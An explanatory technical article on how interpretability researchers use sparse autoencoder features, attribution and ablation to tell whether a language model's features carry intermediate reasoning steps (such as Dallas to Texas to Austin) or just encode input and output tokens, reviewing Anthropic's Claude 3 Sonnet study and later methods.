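# Telling features that carry a language model's intermediate steps from features that encode its input or output tokens

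## What features and layers are, and the observation to be explained

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the network computes these probabilities. One of its main methods breaks the network's internal activity into *features*, which are directions in the space of activations that are active on few inputs and often have a meaning a person can describe, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Hebrew. Researchers rank the features by how much each one affects the model's answer to a given question. For some questions, the top-ranked features include one that represents an intermediate step the model took to reach the answer. For others, they represent only words in the question and the word the model is about to output, and any intermediate step is missing.

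### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should continue with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, traced this example through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. Getting to "Austin" appears to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt. Researchers call an unstated middle item like this the *bridge entity*.

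The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its parallel units, the attention heads, as reading from the vector at one token and writing to the vector at another. In models like GPT-3 and Claude, each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a small ordinary neural network that works on each position separately.

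Neither block replaces the vector it reads; it adds its output to that vector. The vector that a transformer keeps at each token position, and that every layer reads and adds to, is the *residual stream*. In the notation of *MoRFI* (2026), a paper on identifying features, layer $\ell$ makes two additions:

$$b^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell-1}))$$

$$h^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(b^{\ell}))$$

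Here $h^{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer and $h^{\ell}$ the residual stream as it leaves. LayerNorm rescales a vector before a block reads it. If $a^{k}$ and $m^{k}$ stand for what the attention and MLP blocks of layer $k$ wrote, and $h^{0}$ for the embedding, the two lines unroll into a running sum:

$$h^{\ell} = h^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(a^{k} + m^{k}\right)$$

The residual stream halfway up the model is the sum of the original embedding and everything the lower layers have written. What a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, perhaps because so many components compete for a limited number of dimensions.

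After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the residual stream by its unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, $y = W_U h^{L}$ (leaving out a final normalization), and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. The prediction for the Dallas prompt comes from the residual stream at the last token, "is", so attention has to carry anything the model has computed at "Dallas" to that position. For example, a lower layer might write something at "Dallas" that stands for Texas, an attention head might copy it to "is", and a higher layer might combine it with the information that the question is about a capital and write something that favours "Austin". Experiments are needed to determine whether a real model takes these steps, and in this order.

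Some of what reaches the logits skips such steps. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream also carries the embedding directly to the unembedding, unchanged by any layer. This direct path can only help with simple word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but it means that the prompt's tokens stay present in the sum and can have effects of their own.

Since all the layers write into one sum, a researcher can apply the model's final unembedding matrix $W_U$ early and compute $W_U h^{\ell}$ at some layer $\ell < L$. This method of reading an internal vector as tokens is called the *logit lens* and has been in use since 2020. Multiplying a single feature's direction by $W_U$ gives a list of the tokens whose logits the feature directly raises or lowers. However, the logit lens is not reliable at every layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*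 (2023) reports that it failed to give plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, its output is hard to interpret because of "representational drift", meaning that a model may represent the same thing differently at different layers. A meaningless list of tokens from a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer holds nothing of interest.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

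A network's individual neurons are poor units of analysis because most respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

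A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few active features drawn from a very large set, often called a dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use the following version. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, an encoder computes how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

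ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. A decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from the $F$ features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

The column $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$, or $d_i$ for short, is the direction of feature $i$, the thing that the feature contributes to the residual stream when it is active. The encoder and decoder weights come from training, which minimizes this loss, averaged over a large number of activations:

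$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|d_i\|\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The sum after it grows with the total activity of the features, so it favours explanations that use few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. (The length of the decoder column appears in the penalty to close a loophole: otherwise the SAE could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen every direction to compensate.)

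Neither term in the training objective depends on the logits or any later layer. The objective rewards a dictionary for reconstructing the activations from few features, not for finding the directions that the model relies on. Bricken and colleagues note that their training makes "no use of the downstream effects" of a feature on the output. They count this as an advantage because they can then use those effects to check the features independently. Templeton and colleagues call the objective "only a proxy" for what they want.

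The proxy favours common concepts over rare ones, because it rewards features for how much they help with reconstruction over the whole training text. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model that Templeton and colleagues studied, can list all the London boroughs, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. They estimate that a dictionary needs about a billion working features before it is likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The reconstruction may still contain the information about a rare concept without its own feature, because several broader features can specify it together, but no single feature in a ranking will correspond to it. Features can also be trained on other objectives. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains the features at each layer to predict those of the next, with the model's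 output distribution as the anchor at the top.

### Input, output and intermediate features

An *input feature* is one whose activation depends mainly on particular tokens in the text the model has read. On the Dallas prompt, a feature that activates at the word "Dallas", as it does in nearly any text containing that word, is an input feature. An *output feature* is one whose main effect is to raise or lower the probability of particular next tokens, such as a feature active at "is" that does little besides raise the logit of "Austin". *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a counterpart to each definition in the weights. A feature's encoder direction can be compared with the token embeddings, and its decoder direction with the columns of the unembedding matrix.

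An *intermediate feature* stands for a result that the model computes from the input and then uses to compute the output. For the Dallas prompt, this would be a feature for Texas. The definition includes two causal conditions, so being active and having a fitting label isn't enough. First, the input has to produce the feature, so the Texas feature should become inactive if the prompt names Oakland instead of Dallas. Second, the later layers have to use the feature, so removing it while keeping the prompt the same should weaken the model's preference for "Austin", and should do so because the model no longer has the information about the state.

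To count as carrying an intermediate step, a feature must be used by the model, because a model may well represent Texas whenever it reads about Dallas and still get "Austin" by some other route, such as a direct association between the two cities. The Texas feature would then be a by-product. Templeton and colleagues make this point generally about the text samples researchers usually use to label features, noting that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something "and then have no function".

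The same feature can also play different roles on different prompts. In a sentence that contains the word "Texas", a Texas feature may only indicate that the word is present. Questions with an unstated middle item, such as the Dallas prompt, are convenient for this kind of research because they don't contain the word that the feature could be indicating.

### What Anthropic observed in 2024

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published their study in May 2024, though they posted it to arXiv only in May 2026. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Nobody had shown before that SAEs would work on a model of that scale. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65%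 of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

All three SAEs read the residual stream at one point, halfway through the model. The team gave two reasons for using the residual stream. It has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run. They also expected it to reduce cross-layer superposition, where a model spreads one feature over several layers, because the residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers. They acknowledge that this sum still lacks any parts of the feature that later layers contribute. They chose the middle layer because they expected it to contain "interesting, abstract features".

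Some of the evidence they cite for that expectation was informal. One source is a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) about an eight-layer model. The model's final-layer features tended to fire in simple situations, often on single tokens, and to predict plausible next tokens. More abstract features, such as one for text with strong negative emotion, appeared in earlier layers. The note's researchers had the impression that layers 4 to 6 held the most high-level features, but said they had not done a careful census. Their dictionaries also decomposed MLP activations, not the residual stream. Even if the finding is accurate, it describes where abstract features are common, which doesn't establish where a model holds the intermediate result for a particular question.

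On some prompts, the middle layer had features that represented intermediate results. The team ranked features by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of each feature's contribution to the answer, and by ablation, which sets a feature to zero and measures the change. For a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, features for Los Angeles and California were among the five with the largest effect, though the prompt names neither place. On other prompts, the top-ranked features related mainly to the model's output or were lower-level features representing the input, and the team found no interesting intermediate computation.

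Templeton and colleagues suspect that these failures occur because most of the relevant computation happens "prior to or following the middle residual stream layer". If so, they expect that ranking the features of a layer closer to the input or the output would turn up more of the intermediate steps. They mention preliminary results, not included in the paper, which suggest that SAEs at other layers can reveal the intermediate steps of various other computations. They describe the Kobe Bryant prompt as "somewhat cherry-picked", but where they report the failures, they don't say how many prompts failed or what those prompts were. We therefore can't tell from the study whether intermediate steps were missing rarely or usually.

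Their suspicion also assumes that the model computed an intermediate result, that this result is present at some other depth but hard to see in the middle, and that an SAE at the right depth would have a feature for it. Some of these claims could be true without the others. The part about earlier layers is less obvious, because whatever an early layer writes should still be in the running sum at the middle unless something has removed it.

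Researchers can now study features at more than one layer of a model. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models process stories, uses ready-made residual-stream SAEs at the output of every layer of three models: GPT-2 (12 layers), a Gemma model (26) and a Llama model (32).

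## Ranking the features at one layer by their effect on the output

An intermediate step can be missing from a list of top features because the layer doesn't hold it, or because the ranking method placed it too low for anyone to notice. Templeton and colleagues found the California feature on the Kobe Bryant prompt by estimating how much each active feature affected the answer, ranking the features by that effect, and then checking the estimates. Each stage involves a choice or an approximation that can lower an intermediate feature's rank.

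### How the calculation works

The researcher first picks a target token, usually the correct answer, and a baseline token to compare it with. The quantity to explain is the difference between their logits:

$$m = y_{\text{target}} - y_{\text{baseline}}$$

The difference is more useful than the target's logit alone because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. A feature that raises every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. The average logit of all tokens can also serve as the baseline.

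A backward pass through the later layers then computes the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m$, which is the rate at which $m$ changes as each coordinate of the residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ changes. The attribution of feature $i$ is its activation times the dot product of this gradient with the feature's decoder vector:

$$\text{attr}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\left(d_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m\right)$$

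The dot product gives the change in $m$ per unit of the feature, and the activation says how many units are present. Turning the feature off subtracts $f_i d_i$ from $\mathbf{x}$, so the attribution is a straight-line estimate of the resulting loss:

$$m(\mathbf{x}) - m(\mathbf{x} - f_i d_i) \approx \text{attr}_i$$

A feature that is active at several token positions gets a separate attribution at each one.

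Take a made-up residual stream with three dimensions, "Sacramento" as the target, "Albany" as the baseline, and a gradient of $(0.6, -0.3, 0)$. Three features are active:

| Feature | Activation | Decoder vector | Dot product with gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| New York | 1.5 | (0, 1, 0) | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| The word "is" | 10 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

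The feature for "is" is five times as active as the California feature, but its direction has no effect on this choice between two cities.

In the last stage, the researcher ablates one feature at one position and measures how far $m$ falls. If removing the California feature lowers $m$ from 2.0 to 1.5, its ablation effect is 0.5, whereas the attribution estimate was 0.6. The two values differ because the later layers are not linear.

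Ablation needs a forward pass for every feature at every position, whereas one backward pass gives all the attributions. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers therefore often use attribution to make a shortlist and ablate only the features on it.

A common variant replaces an activation with its value on a second prompt instead of with zero. Making this replacement and running the model is called *activation patching*, and estimating its effect with gradients is called *attribution patching*. Anthropic's formula is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value.

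### Two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues studied two prompts in detail using the smallest of their three dictionaries, and ablated every active feature on each prompt.

The first prompt is: John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels. The target was "sad" and the baseline "happy". Attribution and ablation gave the same top two features:

- A feature for someone expressing a need to be alone or have time to themselves. It is active from the word "alone" onwards.
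- A feature for sadness, crying and grief, which is active on "John feels".

The researchers conclude that by the middle layer the model has partly inferred John's mood, and that the later layers still use what he said. Sorting the features by average activation is less informative. Several of the most active features respond to the start of the text. The feature for wanting to be alone comes next, followed by one for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone".

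The sadness feature could be an intermediate feature, holding a conclusion about John that later layers use, or an output feature for the word "sad", and its label doesn't show which. It ranks high in either case, because the answer is itself a word for sadness.

The second prompt avoids this problem because its intermediate steps and its answer are different things. It reads "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and the target was "Sacramento". The baseline was "Albany", the model's most likely alternative among capitals that are a single token. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for:

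- Kobe Bryant
- California
- capitals
- Los Angeles
- the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team

The top five features by attribution were the same, in a slightly different order. The California feature activates most strongly on text after a mention of California, not on the name itself, so it doesn't look like a simple detector for the word.

Someone looking only at the most active features would probably have missed the chain. Ranked by activation across the prompt, the Lakers feature was 70th, the California feature was 97th, and the Los Angeles feature, which also responds to the city's telephone area codes, was 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attributions. Across the features active on the John and Kobe Bryant prompts, the correlation with ablation effect was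 about 0.81 for attribution and only 0.12 for activation.

The features might still have scored highly only because they relate to Kobe Bryant. As a control, Templeton and colleagues asked about his team's biggest rival, with "Boston" (for the Boston Celtics) as the target. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. This is good evidence that the later layers use the California feature when the question requires the state, and not whenever the text concerns Bryant. But the control still names Bryant, so it doesn't test whether changing the player would change the feature. Swapping one feature for another tests that more directly.

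### How the baseline token changes the ranking

The researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked the Kobe Bryant prompt and that the results depend on the baseline token. With some other baseline tokens, attribution and ablation picked out less obviously relevant features, broadly related to trivia questions or geographical locations. The researchers suspect that these features steer the model towards naming a city instead of completing the sentence with something true but useless, such as that the capital of the state is the capital of the state.

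This follows from how the logit difference is calculated. Suppose a California feature adds 1.5 to the logits of both "Sacramento" and "Oakland", while a feature for capital cities adds 2 to the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany" but nothing to that of "Oakland". With "Albany" as the baseline, the California feature scores 1.5 and the capitals feature 0. With "Oakland" as the baseline, the California feature scores 0 and the capitals feature 2. The model's computation is the same in both cases, but the intermediate step, California, drops out of the ranking in the second.

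In the real experiment, the capitals feature ranked in the top five even though both tokens were capitals. If it had raised the scores of all capitals equally, its effect would have cancelled out. Presumably the later layers combine it with the information about the state, so that it favours Sacramento.

A baseline can also add features to the ranking. A feature that only lowers the logit of "Albany" gets a positive score, although it contributes nothing towards "Sacramento". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use no baseline. They trace state-capital questions through individual neurons instead of SAE features, and measure effects on the sum of the five highest logits. This prevents effects on the answer and a rival from cancelling, but it also gives a positive score to any neuron that raises all five logits.

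When a question has an unstated middle item, the most useful baseline is probably an answer of the same kind that depends on a different middle item. For the Dallas prompt, this would be the capital of another state. Repeating the ranking with several baselines takes little extra work, and it is also informative when a feature appears with one baseline but not another.

### Saturation, cancellation and redundancy

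Even with a good baseline, attribution can be zero for a feature that matters, because of *saturation*. Suppose the output is $\min(f, 1)$ and $f = 3$. A small change in $f$ has no effect on the output, so the gradient and the attribution are both 0. But setting $f$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the ablation effect is 1. A researcher who ablates only the features shortlisted by attribution would never test this one.

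In a transformer, attention is an obvious place for saturation. A head distributes its attention over positions with a softmax, and when only one position's score varies, that position's weight is a sigmoid function of its score. Suppose a Texas feature at "Dallas" raises this score from 0 to 5 for a head at "is". The weight is then 0.993 and the slope is only about 0.0066, so the straight-line estimate of the loss from removing the feature is 0.03. Removing it actually lowers the weight to 0.5, a loss of 0.49, which is about fifteen times the estimate.

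Kramár and colleagues saw signs of this in Pythia-12B, an open model. Many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine where a head attends. Replacing them changed the attention weights substantially.

They also found errors from *cancellation*. A component can affect the output both directly and indirectly, through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the indirect effect is misestimated by 10%, as −0.99, the estimated total drops to 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

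Ablation avoids both of these errors because it runs the real model, but it can understate a feature's effect when there is *redundancy*. Suppose the output is $\min(f_1 + f_2, 1)$ and both features are at 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each has an ablation effect of 0, even though removing both lowers the output to 0. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, the Lakers and Los Angeles features both point to California, so removing just one might have had little effect. Both had large ablation effects, so any redundancy was only partial.

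Larger dictionaries could make the problem worse by splitting one feature into several. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. If several such features are active together, removing one may change the output very little. The simplest way to check for this is to ablate related features as a group.

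### Integrated gradients, AtP\* and RelP

Researchers have developed three main ways to improve on the basic gradient. *Integrated gradients* replaces the slope at the current activation with the average slope on the way there from zero:

$$\text{IG}(f) = f \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\right|_{\alpha f} d\alpha$$

In the saturation example, the slope is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest. The average is 1/3, and multiplying by $f = 3$ gives 1, the same result as ablation. In practice, one adds up gradients at a few points. Ten evenly spaced points, as Arora and colleagues used, would give 0.9 here.

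For a single feature, the exact integral equals the ablation effect, because integrating the slope gives the total change. It therefore also misses redundant features. The results differ if all the features at the layer grow from zero together. In the redundancy example, the slope is then 1 for the first half of the path, and each feature gets 0.5. Scaling the features together also takes less compute, because each backward pass gives the slopes for all of them.

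*AtP\** is Kramár and colleagues' correction of attribution patching. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. This adds less compute than two forward passes. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example above, blocking the layer that carries the −0.99 reveals the direct effect of 1.0.

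In one test on Pythia-12B, both changes made the method miss fewer important components, and most of the improvement came from the attention correction. The evidence that the second change works by undoing cancellation is mixed. For the three worst misses that it fixed, the direct effects were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two ratios imply heavy cancellation, but the third component had no direct effect to cancel.

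Kramár and colleagues also recommend using activation patching on the highest-ranked components to remove false positives, then patching random subsets of the rest. The second check puts a statistical bound on the effect of any component the ranking missed, which helps when asking whether a step is absent. However, they tested neurons and attention components. Templeton and colleagues mention AtP\* as a possible improvement for SAE features but report no results with it.

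*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), short for relevance patching, replaces the gradient in the backward pass with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output's score back through the network and is designed to keep the total constant. For many nonlinear operations, this means writing the output as the input times a factor and treating the factor as fixed. In the examples here, with $f = 3$, $\min(f, 1)$ equals $f$ times 1/3, and treating the 1/3 as fixed gives the feature a score of 1. With two redundant features, the factor is 1/2, and each feature gets a score of 0.5.

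| Method | $\min(f, 1)$, with $f = 3$ | $\min(f_1 + f_2, 1)$, each feature at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0 | 0 each |
| Ablation, one feature at a time | 1 | 0 each |
| Integrated gradients, one feature at a time | 1 | 0 each |
| Integrated gradients, all features together | 1 | 0.5 each |
| Freezing the factor, as in RelP | 1 | 0.5 each |

RelP also freezes the attention weights, so a feature whose only role is to direct a head's attention gets no credit. AtP\* is designed to measure this kind of effect more accurately.

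To measure the gain, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. They compared each method's estimates with the effects measured by activation patching in eight models. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, compared with 0.956 for RelP. Across the models, the gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Anthropic's figure of 0.81 for ordinary attribution is much higher, but the two tests used different models and components and replaced the activations with different values.

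The advantage is much smaller for SAE features. In Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP selected features about as well as integrated gradients did, with less computation. Arora and colleagues compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using one backward pass for RelP and ten for integrated gradients. They judged each selection by how well the model kept its preference for the correct verb form when they set everything outside the selection to its average. RelP did better in almost all settings, but only slightly better for SAEs on MLP outputs. It did no better for SAEs on the residual stream, the kind that Anthropic used, so its main benefit there is speed.

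### How well attribution predicts real interventions

Two prompts are weak evidence for trusting attribution. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested it more broadly in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, using eleven tasks that include naming capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic. They ran these tasks on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a residual-stream SAE at one layer, and tracked the log-probability of the correct answer as the output.

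They asked whether attribution predicts the effect of changing a feature better than scores that only observe it. Researchers often choose features whose activity correlates with some behaviour across many prompts, but that correlation can be high even for a feature the model never uses. In an example from the paper, two coordinates of the activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second. In a regression, the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does not affect the output. A Texas feature that was only a by-product would likewise correlate with the output without affecting it.

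The main observational score in the comparison was a probe coefficient, the slope from a regression of the output on the feature's score at the final token. Guo and colleagues chose the features with the largest coefficients and *steered* with them, adding or subtracting a little of each feature's decoder direction at the final token. In all 380 combinations of feature and task, attribution had the right sign and was closer to the real effect than the coefficient was. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. However, the steering steps were so small that they typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. A gradient should be nearly exact at that scale, so this part of the test mostly shows how inaccurate the coefficient is.

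Larger steering steps are a harder test of the scores. The researchers selected features with FDFI, an observational importance score that allows for dependence between features, and counted how often each score ranked the feature with the strongest steering response first. Choosing at random would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28 combinations of model and task, on average.

| Score | Step of one standard deviation | Step of one maximum activation | Step of five maximum activations |
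|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Attribution is far ahead for steps up to the size of the feature's largest observed activation, though at that size it is wrong in 12 of the 28 cases. At five times that size, it does little better than chance.

Ablating single features is closer to what Anthropic did. Attribution predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe did so badly partly because it reads only the final token. It predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there, and the researchers counted that as an error. Reading only the final token is a serious weakness when looking for intermediate steps, since a Texas feature might be active only at "Dallas". The correlation between attribution and the real ablation effect averaged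 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models. Anthropic's 0.81 falls within this range, and it would be unwise to assume a value that high for a new model.

Guo and colleagues also used each score to choose sets of up to ten features and ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than the sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23 of the combinations, but the uncertainty range for the average difference included zero. The comparison somewhat favours attribution because attribution selects for the same quantity that the test measures.

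The effects of individual features also don't simply add up. On a prompt about the most widely spoken language in Italy, the separate estimates for ten features selected by attribution added up to an increase of 0.32 in the answer's standardized log-probability. Ablating all ten together lowered it by 0.07. For the two features from this prompt that the researchers examined individually, the effects were close to the estimates.

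Guo and colleagues make claims only about the size of an intervention's effect and leave open whether a feature is the mechanism behind an answer. On a question about the language of Turkey, a feature that represents the country and one that only raises the logit of "Turkish" could have the same attribution. Telling them apart requires looking at what activates each feature and which tokens it promotes.

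## Telling whether a feature follows input tokens, output tokens or neither

To find features that steer a model well, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) defined two scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, one based on what activates a feature and the other on which tokens it promotes. A program can compute both for a whole dictionary, and the scores also sort features by role.

### Input and output scores

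Both scores start from the logit lens. For each feature, Arad and colleagues keep a list, $K_i$, of the 20 tokens whose logits the feature's decoder direction raises most.

For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and record the token on which it peaks in each one. If $T_i$ is the collection of peak tokens, the score is the fraction of them that are on the list:

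$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T_i : t \in K_i\}|}{|T_i|}$$

A feature that peaks on a listed token in 37 of 45 sentences scores 0.82.

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the strongest activation of any feature at that point. They then find the token from $K_i$ that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

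$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The bracket hardly changes the score in practice. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th gets a factor of 0.996. The output score is therefore essentially the probability that the steered model assigns to the most likely token on the list.

Two of their features show the contrast. One, from layer 8, has a list of variants of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model write "school" over and over, so the feature does affect the output, but only as if the model had just read the word "primary". The other, from layer 22, has a list of variants of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair,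 and strong steering produced the word "hair" repeatedly.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2,600 and 4,200 features in total). In the first half of each network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. In between, both scores were low.

Few features scored high on both. One of these hybrids, in layer 18 of the 2B model, has "contact" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Steering with it made the model write "lenses", which was also on the list. As with the "primary" feature, the model seems to continue from a word as if it had just read it. A moderate output score can therefore come from a feature that mainly registers input.

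The output score has two weaknesses for finding intermediate steps. Ten times the strongest activation on the prompt is far outside the normal range, so the feature can have different effects than it does in ordinary use. The bigger problem is that the neutral prompt doesn't ask about a capital, so the score might show that a Texas feature can promote the word "Texas", but not that the model uses the feature to find the capital.

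Arad and colleagues suggest that middle-layer features, which score low on both input and output, may play intermediate roles. If Claude 3 Sonnet resembles Gemma 2 in this respect, the middle layer that Templeton and colleagues studied had many features that weren't tied to particular tokens. Attribution could still have ranked token features highest on some prompts, because it ranks features by their effect on the answer, not by how typical they are of the layer.

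### Reading the roles from the weights

Yiting Liu and Zhi-Hong Deng look for the same distinction without running the model on any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, they compare each feature's encoder direction $e_i$ with the embedding matrix $W_E$, and its decoder direction with the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{input side: } W_E\, e_i \qquad\qquad \text{output side: } W_U\, \text{FinalNorm}(d_i)$$

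Each product has one value per token. High values mark the tokens that should activate the feature (input side) or that the feature should promote (output side).

A feature counts as token-specific on one side if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its values concentrate on a few tokens. The cutoff for each of these three criteria is the median in one calibration layer, so the share of features that pass depends partly on the choice of cutoff. Moving the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers the average share on the output side of Gemma 2 9B from 50.5% to 10.0%. The pattern across layers stays almost the same, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original profile.

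In both Gemma 2 models, many features are token-specific in the first layers, fewer in the middle, and many again near the end. This U-shaped curve looks much the same on the input and output sides. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two sides differ. The share of features that are token-specific on the input side is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. On the output side, the share starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer. The two curves cross at about layer 11 of 32, where fewer than 1% of features are token-specific on either side.

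To check the three criteria, Liu and Deng asked a larger model, Llama 3 70B, whether the top five tokens of each sampled feature expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed with the criteria at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a fairly easy test, because the sample contained only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three. It also tests only whether the tokens are coherent, not whether the feature plays the role one would infer from them.

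The ablation experiment is more relevant. In eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama 3.1 8B, it ablated up to 100 features that were token-specific on the output side, each on the text that activates it most, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. The control for each feature was a non-specific feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length. Across layers, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the tested features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The tested feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

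These controls are looser than they sound, because the researchers matched the length of the decoder direction but not the activation that multiplies it. They used the text on which the tested feature peaks, so that feature was probably much more active than its control. Some of the gap may come from removing a larger vector, but the gap is so wide that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

Ablation also tests only what a feature writes. It can't show which tokens activated the feature, so Liu and Deng treat their input-side results as predictions from the weights. Testing those predictions would require changing the tokens in the prompt and checking whether the feature switches off.

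### Why tied embeddings blur input with output

A difference between Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B explains much of this. Gemma 2 has *tied* embeddings, so it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits ($W_E = W_U$). Llama 3.1 8B uses two separate matrices.

Suppose the embedding of "hair" is $(1, 0)$, and an early feature reads this direction and writes it back unchanged. The feature only registers that the word is present. In a tied model, the unembedding vector for "hair" is also $(1, 0)$, so the feature matches "hair" on both the input and output sides. In an untied model, the unembedding vector could be $(0, 1)$. The same feature would then score 1 on the input side and 0 on the output side, which would show that it follows the input token.

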